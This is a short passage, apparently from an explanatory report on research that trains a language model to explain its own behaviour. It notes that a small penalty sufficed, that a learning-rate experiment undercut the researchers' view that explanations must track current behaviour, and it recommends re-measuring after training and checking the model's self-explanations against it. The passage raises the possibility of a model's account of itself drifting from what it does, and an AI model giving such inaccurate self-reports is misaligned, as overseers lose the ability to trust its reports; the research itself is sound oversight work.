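A very small penalty (λ of about 0.005) was enough. The researchers think the training explanations have to stay close to the model's current behaviour, but one of their own experiments, which varied the learning rate, gave evidence against this. Until somebody understands the effect better, a developer should repeat the measurements after all other training has finished and compare them with the model's explanations of itself.
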